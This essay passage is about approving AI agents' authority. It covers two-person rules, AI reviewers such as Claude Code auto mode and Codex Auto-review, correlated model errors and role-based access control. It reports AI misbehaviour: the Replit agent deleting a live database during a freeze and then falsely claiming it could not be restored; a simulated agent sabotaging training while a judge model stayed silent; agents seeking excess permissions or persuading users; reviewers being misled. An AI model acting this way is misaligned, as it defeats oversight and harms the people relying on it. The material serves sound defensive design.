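Horten also describes an experiment by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch in which two people who couldn't communicate had to agree before offering a bribe. Requiring two people reduced bribery when the game was repeated but had no effect when it was played once. In *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019) found that the rule reduced corruption by making the briber less certain of success. The benefit disappeared when a go-between knew the lowest bribe an official would take. A head of customer service who knows that the fraud manager signs anything below $300 has a similar advantage.

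These games leave out an important strength of two-person rules, which is that an official who proposes a corrupt deal to a colleague risks being reported, dismissed or prosecuted. Schikora's participants were anonymous and faced no such risk. Also, most managers who approve too much authority for an agent aren't taking bribes. The experiments are therefore poor evidence of how often real approvers collude, but they do show that a veto is weak protection if its holder gains from saying yes and can discuss the decision with someone else who gains.

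### How two approvers come to act as one

Two people can both approve a bad grant without either making an error. A deputy with the same bonus as the head of customer service, and as little to lose, has the same 50% cut-off. If both correctly estimate a request's risk at 30%, both will sign it, even if they work separately. Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2016) found in *Bribery* that bribes distorted a referee's judgement when she could keep only the winner's bribe. Likewise, a deputy who gets a bonus only if refunds speed up has a stake in approving the request.

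Rank can have the same effect as a shared bonus. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question what a senior nurse has prepared. An analyst whose boss has already signed is in a worse position, because the boss also decides on promotions. Having the analyst decide first, without seeing the boss's view, would help a little. But the boss will probably find out who refused, so it's safer to choose a second signer whose career the boss doesn't control.

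Traded favours are harder to see. Suppose the heads of customer service and marketing approve each other's requests for more powerful agents. Neither gains directly from the other's agent, so each looks independent on any single form. But each knows that if they refuse the other's request this month, the other may refuse theirs next month. They need no explicit agreement, just as the bribers in Schikora's game paid first and could not force the officials to return the favour. Rotating approvers, as NIST advises, makes favours harder to repay. The retailer could also look for pairs of managers who approve each other's requests unusually often.

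Finally, each signer may rely on the other. Zhao and colleagues warn that double-checking can shift responsibility between two nurses, so that each pays less attention. Suppose this makes each of two approvers pass 35% of bad requests instead of 20%. At r = 0.5, both would pass about 24% of bad requests, more than the 20% that one careful approver would pass.

Routine makes this more likely. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, calls the required second signature "performative at best". One nurse saw little reason to repeat the whole check for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts. A manager renewing the same agent's permissions for the fourth time might feel the same way.

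Signers may also disagree about what they are signing. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, a study of 16 English hospital trusts, describes one trust where the second signature was intended to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings. Nurses in the study's focus group thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe. At the retailer, the finance director might sign because the savings look right and assume that the fraud manager has tested the agent, while the fraud manager assumes that finance has set aside money for losses. The form should state what each person is certifying and include the evidence for it.

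### The EU's rule for biometric matches

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires a second person's confirmation in one narrow situation, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a street camera with a database. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

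The requirement doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are some of the most important uses of the technology, so the exception could be large. Under the Act's introductory text, the two people may come from the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. The law therefore requires two separate checks, but neither checker has to come from outside the team.

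The rule isn't in force yet. On 24 July 2026, the EU published amendments that delayed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the group that includes biometric identification.

Article 14(5) covers acting on a system's output, not granting the system authority. If a shopping centre's software matches a visitor to a list of banned people, two employees must confirm the match before a guard acts on it. The article doesn't require two people to approve connecting the software to another hundred cameras, although that decision could expose thousands more visitors to false matches.

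### Choosing the second signer

A colleague from the same team is often enough to catch a slip. For example, a developer who means to let a coding agent run one test command may write a rule that covers every command. A teammate who knows the code can spot this quickly, and neither of them wants the agent to delete their files. The teammate should read the rule before hearing what it is supposed to do, and shouldn't depend on the developer for promotion. Review within the team works best when the team can undo a mistake and would bear most of the harm.

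When a team gains from giving an agent more authority and other people would bear much of the loss, the second signer should be someone who doesn't share the team's targets and is outside the requester's chain of command. The European bank's risk managers, for example, didn't share the loan officers' bonuses.

An outsider may not understand the agent, so it helps to involve a teammate as well. For the $500 limit, an engineer in customer service could confirm that the setting does what the request says, and the finance director could decide whether the company should accept the risk. The engineer's signature shouldn't count towards that decision. If the possible loss is large enough to justify a second opinion on the risk, the retailer could ask the fraud manager, who should write down their opinion before speaking to the finance director or the head of customer service.

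## Whether an AI system may be the approver

A company that runs hundreds of agents may receive more requests for more authority than its finance director and fraud manager can read. An AI system could approve some of them in seconds, and it has no bonus that depends on faster refunds. But it can make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews, and the person who switches it on may be the one who wants the requests approved.

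### Rules, AI reviewers and agents

A fixed policy program applies rules that people wrote in advance. The retailer's payment software might block any refund above $50 that lacks an employee's approval, however good the agent's reasons. The people who wrote the rule made the decision, so any conflict of interest is theirs. If the head of customer service has permission to change the limit and raises it to $500, the program will enforce the new limit just as strictly.

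An AI reviewer is a model that reads each request and judges it. It can handle requests that no rule covers, but it can also misjudge them, and a cleverly worded document may mislead it.

An agent can also approve another agent's request, or its own. Suppose the refund agent must ask a supervisor agent before exceeding its limit, and both run on the same model with instructions to close complaints quickly. The supervisor then has the same reasons to approve the request as the refund agent has to make it.

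*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* tested how well models follow an instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation. Three models from different families each judged 150 cases five times, and together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One model treated "please execute this" as approval and permitted every dangerous operation. The other two also demanded confirmation for legitimate deletions. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, even with the models' randomness setting at zero.

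The study's own system instead used a fixed 17-rule policy and a sandbox that limited what the agent could reach. It let 7.7% of attacks succeed, compared with 98.3% without any protection. Without the sandbox, 30.8% succeeded, so the sandbox provided much of the protection. The system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. The models and the full system were tested on different cases, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the fixed rules gave the same answer each time.

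### AI reviewers in coding tools

Claude Code's auto mode uses an AI reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier. According to Anthropic, Claude Code first applies any fixed rules that forbid a proposed action or require a person's answer. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, says the agent can then read files and edit those inside the project folder without review, while the classifier reviews everything else. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

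OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Codex works inside a sandbox, and a separate agent approves or denies its requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials, so it stopped to ask the user three times instead of 720.

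The two products differ in who switches the AI reviewer on. According to *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026), the user was the default reviewer in Codex as of May 2026, and someone has to select the AI reviewer in a configuration file. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the starting mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and manual mode on Enterprise. Users can change modes with a keystroke unless an administrator has removed auto mode. They can't change modes by asking the agent in chat, or turn on auto mode in a project's own settings file.

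Administrators can also choose for everyone, as when the healthcare technology company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. The decision therefore usually belongs to a developer whose work goes faster, an employer that wants more output, or a supplier that earns more when agents run longer.

Auto-review gives Codex more autonomy because it removes a person from nearly every decision to leave the sandbox. OpenAI describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which is true of the agent's authority, since Codex gets no new folders or network access. But because of the added autonomy, a company should decide on Auto-review as carefully as on any other grant.

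### Published error rates

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the human testers. Keeping the testers as a second check would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%, because they refused just six of the 116 commands that auto mode's classifier missed.

Other tests gave a wide range of results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with invented cases, and Anthropic then strengthened it. Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on invented cases in which an agent overstepped its task, and on others in which hidden instructions were meant to hijack the agent. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test of auto mode from spring 2026, which used ambiguous requests to change software systems.

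| Source of the figure | Reviewer | What it had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Auto mode | Clearly dangerous commands | 89% |
| Apollo Research, for Anthropic | Auto mode, after strengthening | Invented attacks | 93% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Auto-review | Invented cases of overstepping | 90.3% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Auto-review | Hidden instructions, three types of attack | 99.3% |
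| Machine Heart | Auto mode, early version | Risky actions in 128 ambiguous scenarios | 19% |

The low figure comes from the only test here that didn't involve the developer. The test used deliberately hard cases, and many risky changes never reached the classifier because the agent made them by editing files. Anthropic has since improved the classifier. But a request for more authority usually resembles these ambiguous cases more than a clearly dangerous command. The same request to raise a refund limit to $500 may be sensible at one company and reckless at another.

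Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but users chose their own modes, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing safer work. An AI model graded the harm, so it could have missed the same things as the classifier.

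Neither developer promises that its reviewer is safe. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have stopped, and that it can't see what an agent does inside the sandbox. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Shared errors between models

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities* that having one AI agent review another's actions protects less than having one person review another's. Agents trained on similar data probably have similar blind spots, and the same deceptive document may fool both. Gekker and colleagues therefore advise against using agents to review agents as the main safeguard, and prefer human review, limits built into hardware, or mathematical proof that software obeys a rule.

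This advice draws on experts' judgement, and some of its authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services. But several studies have since measured the shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including those from different companies. If 0.21 also held for requests, two AI reviewers that each pass 10% of bad requests would both pass about 2.9% of them, by the formula for two approvers. If their errors were independent, they would both pass 1%.

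Even without any self-preference, models can also favour answers like their own because they make the same mistakes. If the right answer is 7 but the agent and its reviewer both calculate 9, the reviewer will mark 9 as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same company or family. They underrated models more accurate than themselves. If a company upgrades its agent but keeps an old reviewer, the reviewer may therefore refuse more good work.

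Many companies use an agent and a reviewer from the same developer. When Claude Code's auto mode launched in March 2026, the classifier that served as its reviewer appeared to be Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Buying the reviewer from another developer may help less than hoped. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of AI judge, and more expensive versions didn't remove them. Some of these shared errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters who supplied the answers treated as correct.

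An AI reviewer may also lack the information it needs. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. Each wrong piece was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. Seven lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while three strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The reviewers accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one in only 4% to 19% of pairs. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without a separate statement of what the code should do, a reviewer can only compare the code with itself, which could explain results like these.

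A reviewer may also share the agent's preferences. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) describes a simulation by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. An AI judge read the record and didn't report the sabotage, because it had the same objection. The case was constructed, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

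None of this proves that any two people are better than any two models. The pairs of nurses in the simulated drug checks missed errors together about as often as a correlation of 0.5 would predict, well above 0.21, though the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. The advantage of a human approver may mostly be access to other information. The fraud manager can telephone a customer, or remember a trick that thieves used last Christmas.

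### Authority that rises and falls with evidence

A company could let evidence about an agent change its authority automatically, instead of asking a model to judge each request. Shajari's proposal, assurance-conditioned authorisation, works this way. A "principal", meaning the person or organisation the agent acts for, declares a ceiling. Within that ceiling, the software calculates how much authority the current evidence justifies. For a single spending limit, the rule amounts to

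limit in force = the smaller of (ceiling, limit that policy allows on current evidence).

Evidence counts only if it is valid, meaning genuine and not expired, and applies to present conditions. The refund agent's excellent record on $40 claims is valid, but it doesn't apply to $480 claims. A test of last year's model remains genuine after the retailer installs a new model, but it may no longer apply.

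Shajari tried the scheme on a simulated trading agent with a ceiling of $30,000 per order. In normal markets, the policy let the agent place real orders of up to $10,000. When the market entered conditions that the agent's tests hadn't covered, the software cut the limit to $1,000 and stopped real trading, so the agent could only propose practice orders for a person to approve. The software restored the $10,000 limit when the market returned to normal. Given the same evidence, a more tolerant policy kept real trading and set the limit at $5,000. The limit therefore depended on both the evidence and how much risk someone had decided to accept.

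An agent's authority should shrink when a company replaces the model, when conditions change, or when monitors find that untrusted text is influencing the agent. It can grow after sustained good results in simulations, practice accounts or small real tasks. The agent may ask for more authority but may not decide whether its own results are good enough. Shajari tested only cutting and restoring authority, not increasing it from a low starting point, so the part of the method that would replace an approver of new authority is untested.

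The agent's authority stops growing at the ceiling because evidence about the agent can't determine how much money its owner is willing to lose. A good record might show that the agent pays 1% of claims wrongly, but someone accountable for the money has to accept that loss. The ceiling also limits the damage if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

The scheme assumes the ceiling has already been set, so it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. If the head of customer service acts as the principal, they can set a ceiling of $5,000 and let the software raise the limit step by step without anyone making another decision. The finance director should instead set both the ceiling and the policy for determining the limit from evidence.

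Whoever supplies the evidence has similar power. Shajari bars the agent from certifying its own evidence but doesn't require the evidence to come from a separate department. The customer service team could therefore measure its own agent's mistakes, much as the office at JPMorgan developed the model that measured its own risk. Shajari also assumes that nobody forges or suppresses the evidence, and warns that an agent that can recognise a test may behave better during the test than at work.

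The retailer could have fraud investigators check a random sample of the agent's decisions on claims between $50 and $200. If the agent wrongly approved 1% of claims, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding no mistakes in a sample of 300. A sample with no mistakes would be good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, and the software could then raise the limit to $200.

### The agent as advocate

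An agent that asks for wider access is arguing for one side, like the analysts in Dewatripont and Tirole's theory. It needn't intend to deceive anyone. Trębacz and colleagues explain that developers optimise the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle. In one incident at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account, but auto mode blocked it. A busy manager who read only that the agent "needs a role for billing access" might have approved it.

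More capable agents may also be more persuasive. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for Apollo Research, advise organisations to plan for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more permissions. This is a warning about a possible risk, not a measured result. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* describes a related weakness in its own design. The sandbox automatically refuses requests for wider access when nobody is present, but when a person is there, the agent can ask and the person may give in.

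One defence is to keep the agent's arguments away from the approver. Claude Code's classifier reads the user's request and the proposed action, but not the agent's own messages or the results its tools return. Pik (2026) calls this classifier "reasoning-blind". This makes it harder to persuade, but it may also block actions that the agent had a good reason to take.

A finance director deciding on a $500 limit needs more information than that, but it should come from sources other than the agent. Even if the agent drafts the request, the director should get the payment records directly from the payment system and the error rate from the investigators. Gekker and colleagues recommend approval screens that let reviewers check a summary against the raw data, which would help if the director checks a few entries.

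A second AI system could write the case against the request. This takes little effort and might turn up something useful, but both systems could miss the same danger. It would also help if the form included questions that people wrote in advance, such as how much the agent could pay out in one night if a fraudster learned to fool it, and whether the retailer could get the money back.

### Which grants software can approve

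Automation has advantages. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' performance declined over long sessions, but the classifier's didn't. Automation also saves time. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Fixed rules are also consistent, though the repeated runs showed that models are less so.

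A model has no bonus or sales target, but the people who configure it may, so this is less of a safeguard than it seems. Vorwerck describes teams at Garner Health that learned to make the classifier more or less permissive for their work. This may be sensible for a team protecting its own code. But a head of customer service who can adjust the reviewer that judges customer service's requests has in effect chosen the approver, as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors.

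A fixed program is well suited to reducing an agent's authority, because a mistaken cut usually causes only a delay and a person can reverse it. The program can also approve grants below the ceiling when it can check the conditions itself. For example, it could give a coding agent one day's access to a test database that contains no customer records.

An AI reviewer is more useful for single actions within an agent's existing authority, and for brief grants whose worst result is small and reversible. On larger requests, it could have the power to object but not to approve. Its mistakes would then cause delays instead of bad grants, provided the human approver doesn't become less careful because the AI raised no objection.

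By default, auto mode blocks the agent from giving out access permissions, approving its own code, or merging a change that no person has approved. It also blocks the agent from typing into its own interface, which would let it change its own permissions. Some of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed for Anthropic keep other decisions for themselves. One at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure, and one at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, checks each code review before it goes to another team.

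At the retailer, software could move the refund limit between $50 and $500 as the investigators' results came in. The finance director would still have to approve the $500 ceiling and any change to the rules or the reviewer used below it.

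## Writing the separation into access-control systems

The retailer can announce that the finance director must approve any higher refund limit, but this achieves little if the head of customer service can still change the setting. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, describes a case from July 2025 in which a restriction existed only as an instruction. SaaStr, a business community for software founders, was using a coding agent from Replit. The user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing during a code freeze, but the agent's credentials still let it change the live database, and it erased records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then falsely said that nobody could restore the data.

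Access-control software can enforce a restriction without the cooperation of the agent or its manager. Computer scientists have developed several ways to build separation of duties into it. These work well at stopping people from approving their own requests, but less well at stopping them from approving other people's requests that they would gain from.

### Keeping two roles apart

Many companies use role-based access control, in which an administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as "refund clerk", and then puts people in the role. When a clerk moves to the warehouse, the administrator takes the clerk out of the role instead of revoking each permission separately. *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles* (Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer, 1999) defines a user as a human being or an autonomous agent, so the retailer could put its refund agent in a role too.

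Static separation of duties means that nobody may hold two conflicting roles. Ferraiolo and colleagues (2001), in a proposed US standard, define it by a set of roles and a number n, where no user may hold n or more roles from the set. If the set contains "requester", "approver" and "log auditor", then n = 2 stops anyone from holding two of them, while n = 3 only stops someone from holding all three. Microsoft's *Configure separation of duties checks for an access package in entitlement management* describes a current version, in which an administrator can mark two access packages (bundles of permissions) as incompatible so that someone who has one can't request the other.

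Simon and Zurko (1997) argue in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* that static separation is too rigid for real organisations. For example, the head of customer service might be a good judge of a request from the warehouse, but couldn't approve it if the retailer barred anyone who makes requests from approving other people's.

Dynamic separation lets one person hold both roles but restricts how they use them. The proposed standard's formal rule stops a user from activating both roles in the same session, the period between logging in and logging out. This isn't enough for grants, because the head could file a request, log out, log back in as an approver and approve it. Simon and Zurko describe a stronger form, object-based separation, in which nobody may act twice on the same item. In their more flexible history-based form, one person may take several steps on an item but never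 all of them.

The software can enforce either of these stronger forms only if it records who did what to each item. Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr show that the standard role-based model can't express object-based separation, and propose adding a history of past actions. That history has to carry over when an employee changes jobs. Otherwise, an employee could file a request while working in customer service, transfer to finance, and approve it a month later. Static separation wouldn't prevent this either, because the employee never holds both roles at once.

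*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to the documents that AI agents read. The system it describes stores these documents and tracks their versions. In its governed mode, every new document starts as a draft that agents can't use until a reviewer publishes it, and reviewers can't publish versions they wrote themselves. The system enforces this in the interface that changes a document's status, so nobody can avoid it by altering the app on their own computer. The retailer might want such a rule because a document telling the refund agent to accept claims without a photo could cost as much as a higher limit.

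But ContextNest's rule is off by default. In the default mode, every new document becomes available to agents immediately, which Sulpovar and colleagues consider suitable for people working alone. The governed mode bars only the author from publishing a document. A colleague with the same bonus could still publish it, as could a manager who had told the author what to write.

### Who may assign which role

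Someone still has to decide who may put an agent into a more powerful role. In ARBAC97, the model that Sandhu and colleagues describe, the following relation controls this:

can_assign ⊆ AR × CR × 2^R

AR is the set of administrative roles, CR is the set of possible conditions, and 2^R contains every set of ordinary roles. An entry can_assign(x, y, Z) means a member of administrative role x may assign a user who meets condition y to any role in Z. The condition specifies which roles the user must already hold or must not hold.

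For example, Alice is the security officer for one project in an engineering department. She can assign Bob, who belongs to the department, the role of engineer, production engineer or quality engineer on that project, but not project lead. She can't assign any of these roles to Charlie, who isn't in the department.

The retailer could write this entry:

can_assign(refund approver, refund agent ∧ passed fraud test ∧ ¬suspended, {refunds up to $500})

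The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Only the fraud investigators could assign the role "passed fraud test". The finance director, as refund approver, then couldn't raise an untested agent's limit even by mistake, and the investigators couldn't raise it at all.

If Alice is herself a member of the department, can_assign doesn't stop her from making herself an engineer on the project, so the company needs a separate constraint. ARBAC97 allows such constraints, and an assignment has to satisfy them as well as can_assign. The relation also doesn't cover an administrator who leaves the agent in its existing role and adds a permission to that role. If someone adds "change delivery addresses" to the role "refunds up to $50", every agent in the role gains that permission, although nobody requested it for any of them. ARBAC97 controls these changes through a separate component, and the retailer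 should treat them as grants too.

An administrator's own power can grow in a similar way. In the engineering example, the department's security officer may assign any role that lies between two fixed points in the hierarchy. When the department starts a third project, the officer automatically gains the right to choose its lead. Sandhu and colleagues rightly present this as a convenience, but it also means that creating a role can widen someone's authority.

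Agents that pass work to other agents need similar limits. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes "meta-permissions", which control what permissions an agent may give to others. An agent may be good enough at a task to have a permission without knowing enough to judge whether another agent should have it. The paper suggests that such an agent may need an external verifier to approve the transfer. For example, the retailer could let its agent pay $50 refunds without letting it authorise a translation agent to pay any.

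### A rule for grants

A request to "raise the refund limit" is too vague for anyone to approve safely. It should name the agent, the action, the resource, the limit and the duration. For example, the head of customer service might ask for the refund agent to pay refunds from the customer payments account, up to $500 per order and $10,000 per day, for 90 days. Without the daily limit, a fraudster who learned to fool the agent could collect $500,000 in one night from 1,000 orders.

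The retailer could then apply this rule: no approver may be the requester, a beneficiary, the agent, or anyone acting under their direction, and a high-consequence grant needs two approvers from different reporting lines. Two people are in different reporting lines if neither works under the other and they share no manager below the chief executive. Software could check each request as follows:

1. Start an excluded list with the requester, the agent and every known beneficiary.
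2. Add everyone who works under someone on the list, and every AI agent that someone on the list directs. Repeat until there is nobody left to add.
3. Take the official list of approvers and remove anyone who is on the excluded list.
4. Find which of the remaining approvers have consented to this exact request.
5. For a high-consequence grant, continue only if two of them are in different reporting lines. For any other grant, continue if there is at least one.
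6. Make the change if the request passed step 5. Otherwise, leave the agent's authority as it is.

Suppose the retailer counts any refund limit above $200 as high-consequence, and the chief operating officer has a bonus that depends on how quickly customer service closes complaints. The check would give these results for the $500 request:

| Possible approver | Reports to | May approve? |
|---|---|---|
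| Head of customer service | Chief operating officer | No, requester and beneficiary |
| Deputy head of customer service | Head of customer service | No, works under the requester |
| Chief operating officer | Chief executive | No, beneficiary |
| Security officer | Chief operating officer | No, works under a beneficiary |
| A supervisor agent that the deputy runs | Deputy head | No, acts under an excluded person's direction |
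| Finance director | Chief executive | Yes |
| Financial controller | Finance director | Yes |
| Fraud manager | Head of legal | Yes |

If the finance director and the financial controller both consent, the request still fails at step 5 because one works for the other. It passes if the finance director and the fraud manager consent.

The check can also exclude too many people. If the chief executive had a target for complaint times, step 2 would exclude every employee, and the request would have to go to board members who aren't employees. This might be right for a very dangerous grant, but it would be absurd for a refund limit if the chief executive's only interest were a share of the company's profits. By the earlier arithmetic, the check needs to exclude people with a bonus for fast refunds, but not people whose only stake is a share of profits, because fraud losses would reduce that share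 too.

### What identity systems can't see

A program that checked only who had filed the request would have excluded one person in the table, the head of customer service. Several commercial products work roughly like this. Oracle's *Advanced Access Requests Can't Be Approved by the Requester* explains that approvers can't approve requests they submit, whether for themselves or for others. Okta's identity software also blocks people from approving their own requests when the records list them as their own manager. These rules are useful, but the head could get around them by asking the deputy to file the request.

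Some settings send requests to people who are likely to benefit from them. Microsoft's *Change approval and requestor information settings for an access package* says that approvers can't approve their own requests, but that a company can choose the requester's manager as the approver. In a forum discussion about missing approvers that included KrishnaReddy (2026), another user explained that SailPoint's identity software reassigns a blocked self-approval to the requester's manager by default. At the retailer, the manager would be the chief operating officer, who has the same bonus target.

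The requester may also be the agent. According to Microsoft's guidance on access packages for agents, an agent in Entra can request a package itself, its sponsor can request one on its behalf, or an administrator can assign one directly. In a product demonstration, Microsoft set up a package so that the agent's sponsor had to approve the agent's requests. The refund agent's sponsor would probably be someone in customer service. If it were the head of that department, the agent could request a higher limit and the head could approve it, granting authority to their own department without appearing as the requester.

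The sponsor's name can still help identify the conflict. When a person creates an agent through an application without naming a sponsor, Microsoft usually makes that person the sponsor automatically. The retailer's check could therefore treat the sponsor as a beneficiary unless someone shows otherwise. Owners, who manage the agent's credentials, are often IT staff with less to gain, but a developer who owns an agent they built may want it to succeed.

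A company can also use the access request form to ask who would gain from an approval. Microsoft's *Approve or deny access requests in entitlement management* lists the details that an approver sees, including the name, organisation, dates and business justification, but doesn't mention beneficiaries. Administrators can add compulsory questions to the form, so the retailer could ask, "Whose pay, targets, workload or standing would improve if we approved this?" Microsoft describes the answers as help for the approver, so the retailer itself would need to connect them to the excluded list.

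Some requesters will leave people out, by mistake or on purpose, so the software could also add the requester's managers below the chief executive and anyone whose recorded targets use a measure that the agent affects. This would still miss a consultant whose fee depends on the project, or a marketing director who has promised customers instant refunds. It would also exclude some managers who have no stake. The software should lean towards excluding people, because missing a beneficiary can defeat the rule, while an unnecessary exclusion usually means only that the company has to find another approver. False declarations would at least give auditors something definite to investigate.

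Having several possible approvers can also let a requester choose who decides. In Microsoft's product, only one approver from each stage needs to consent, and a refusal by one ends the request if nobody in that stage has already approved it. If the retailer lists five people, whoever answers first decides, so a requester could telephone the most lenient one before the others have read the email. Choosing one of the five at random for each request would prevent this. The product can also support a more careful arrangement, such as Microsoft's example of a package that needs approval from the employee's manager, then the resource owner, and then a security reviewer who may know of risks that the owner doesn't.

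### Small steps and inherited authority

A requester who can't get around the excluded list may try to make the grant look smaller, much as some loan officers altered borrowers' scores to avoid a review. If only increases of more than $100 needed two approvers, five increases of $90 would raise the refund limit from $50 to $500 without a second approver. Basing the threshold on the resulting limit, like the retailer's $200, prevents this.

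Permissions of different kinds are harder to add up. Microsoft's security team describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent combine information and take actions in ways that nobody authorised. The refund agent might gain permission to change delivery addresses one month and to send replacement goods the next. A fraudster could then persuade it to send a new television to a different address, even though its refund limit was still $50.

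The check should therefore cover everything the agent could do after the grant, not just the new permission. Microsoft recommends tools that analyse an agent's combined permissions, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests writing permission rules as code so that a company can test their overall effect before using them. But even 20 permissions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so nobody will examine them all by hand. The retailer could start from the outcomes it fears most, such as money or customer data leaving the company, and look for combinations that allow them.

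An agent can also gain authority without anyone requesting it if it works through its user's account, as Amazon's Kiro did. If the head of customer service can refund $2,000 and the refund agent uses the head's login, the agent can refund $2,000 too. Microsoft warns that teams often don't decide whether an agent acts under its own identity, its user's, or a mixture of the two, and that the logs may then not show who authorised an action. The retailer should give the agent its own identity and allow an action only when both the agent and the person it is acting for have permission for it. The agent's limit would then stay at $50, whoever was using it.

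Entra agents can share a template called a blueprint, which can spread authority even further. Microsoft says a company can approve a blueprint once and every agent created from it inherits those settings. A blueprint's owners can create more agents without an administrator's role if the application they use has the right permission. An approver who thinks they are deciding about one refund agent might therefore be deciding about 300. A request for a blueprint should state the maximum number of agents and a combined limit for all of them.

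Agents that delegate work create a different risk. Even if an agent passes on very little of its own authority, its helper may already have other permissions. Suppose the refund agent can pay a refund only after a separate warehouse agent has recorded a return. If the refund agent can instruct the warehouse agent to record a return that never arrived, separating the two roles no longer prevents false refunds, even though neither agent has gained a new permission.

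Simon and Zurko similarly say that when people have several accounts, duties have to be separate between users, not just between accounts. The retailer should treat all the accounts and agents one person directs as belonging to that person. It should also treat each transfer of authority between agents as a new request, with the agent that passes on the authority as the requester.

### Old approvals and edited lists

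An approval that was sound when someone gave it can be dangerous a week later. The UT Austin slides show how to tie an approval to one specific request. The software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the request. It stores the hash with the approver's identity, an expiry time 15 minutes later, and a random number that it will accept only once. Just before acting, it checks all of these again, along with any conditions the approver relied on. In the slides' example of publishing a make-up quiz, the software confirms that no student has attempted the quiz and that nobody has changed the questions.

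For the refund limit, the conditions might be that the agent still runs the model the investigators tested and that its current limit is still $50. If the customer service team has replaced the model since the finance director approved the request, the software should stop and require a new request. Fifteen minutes may be too short for a change an engineer has to schedule, so the retailer could allow a day. This deadline for using the approval is separate from the 90 days the grant would last.

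The single-use number prevents anyone from reusing an old approval. If the fraud manager cut the limit back to $50 after a wave of false claims, the head of customer service could otherwise resubmit the earlier approval before it expired and restore the $500 limit, because the text of the request would be identical. The software also shouldn't treat silence as consent. Microsoft's product automatically denies a request if nobody decides before the deadline.

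Someone who wants a request approved may find it easier to change the approvers than to persuade them. An Entra agent's owner can add or replace its sponsors, and a sponsor can also change them. If the company has made the sponsor the approver, as in Microsoft's demonstration, the owner can choose who approves. The managers of an access package can also edit its approval settings at any time, so one of them could reduce three stages of approval to one, let a request through, and then restore the other two.

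ContextNest keeps its reviewers' names in a file alongside the documents, and the most specific entry takes priority. Someone who can edit the file could name a friendly reviewer for a single document and override the reviewer responsible for the whole collection. ContextNest can provide evidence of tampering, but Sulpovar and colleagues say other controls are needed to prevent an authorised person from making a harmful edit.

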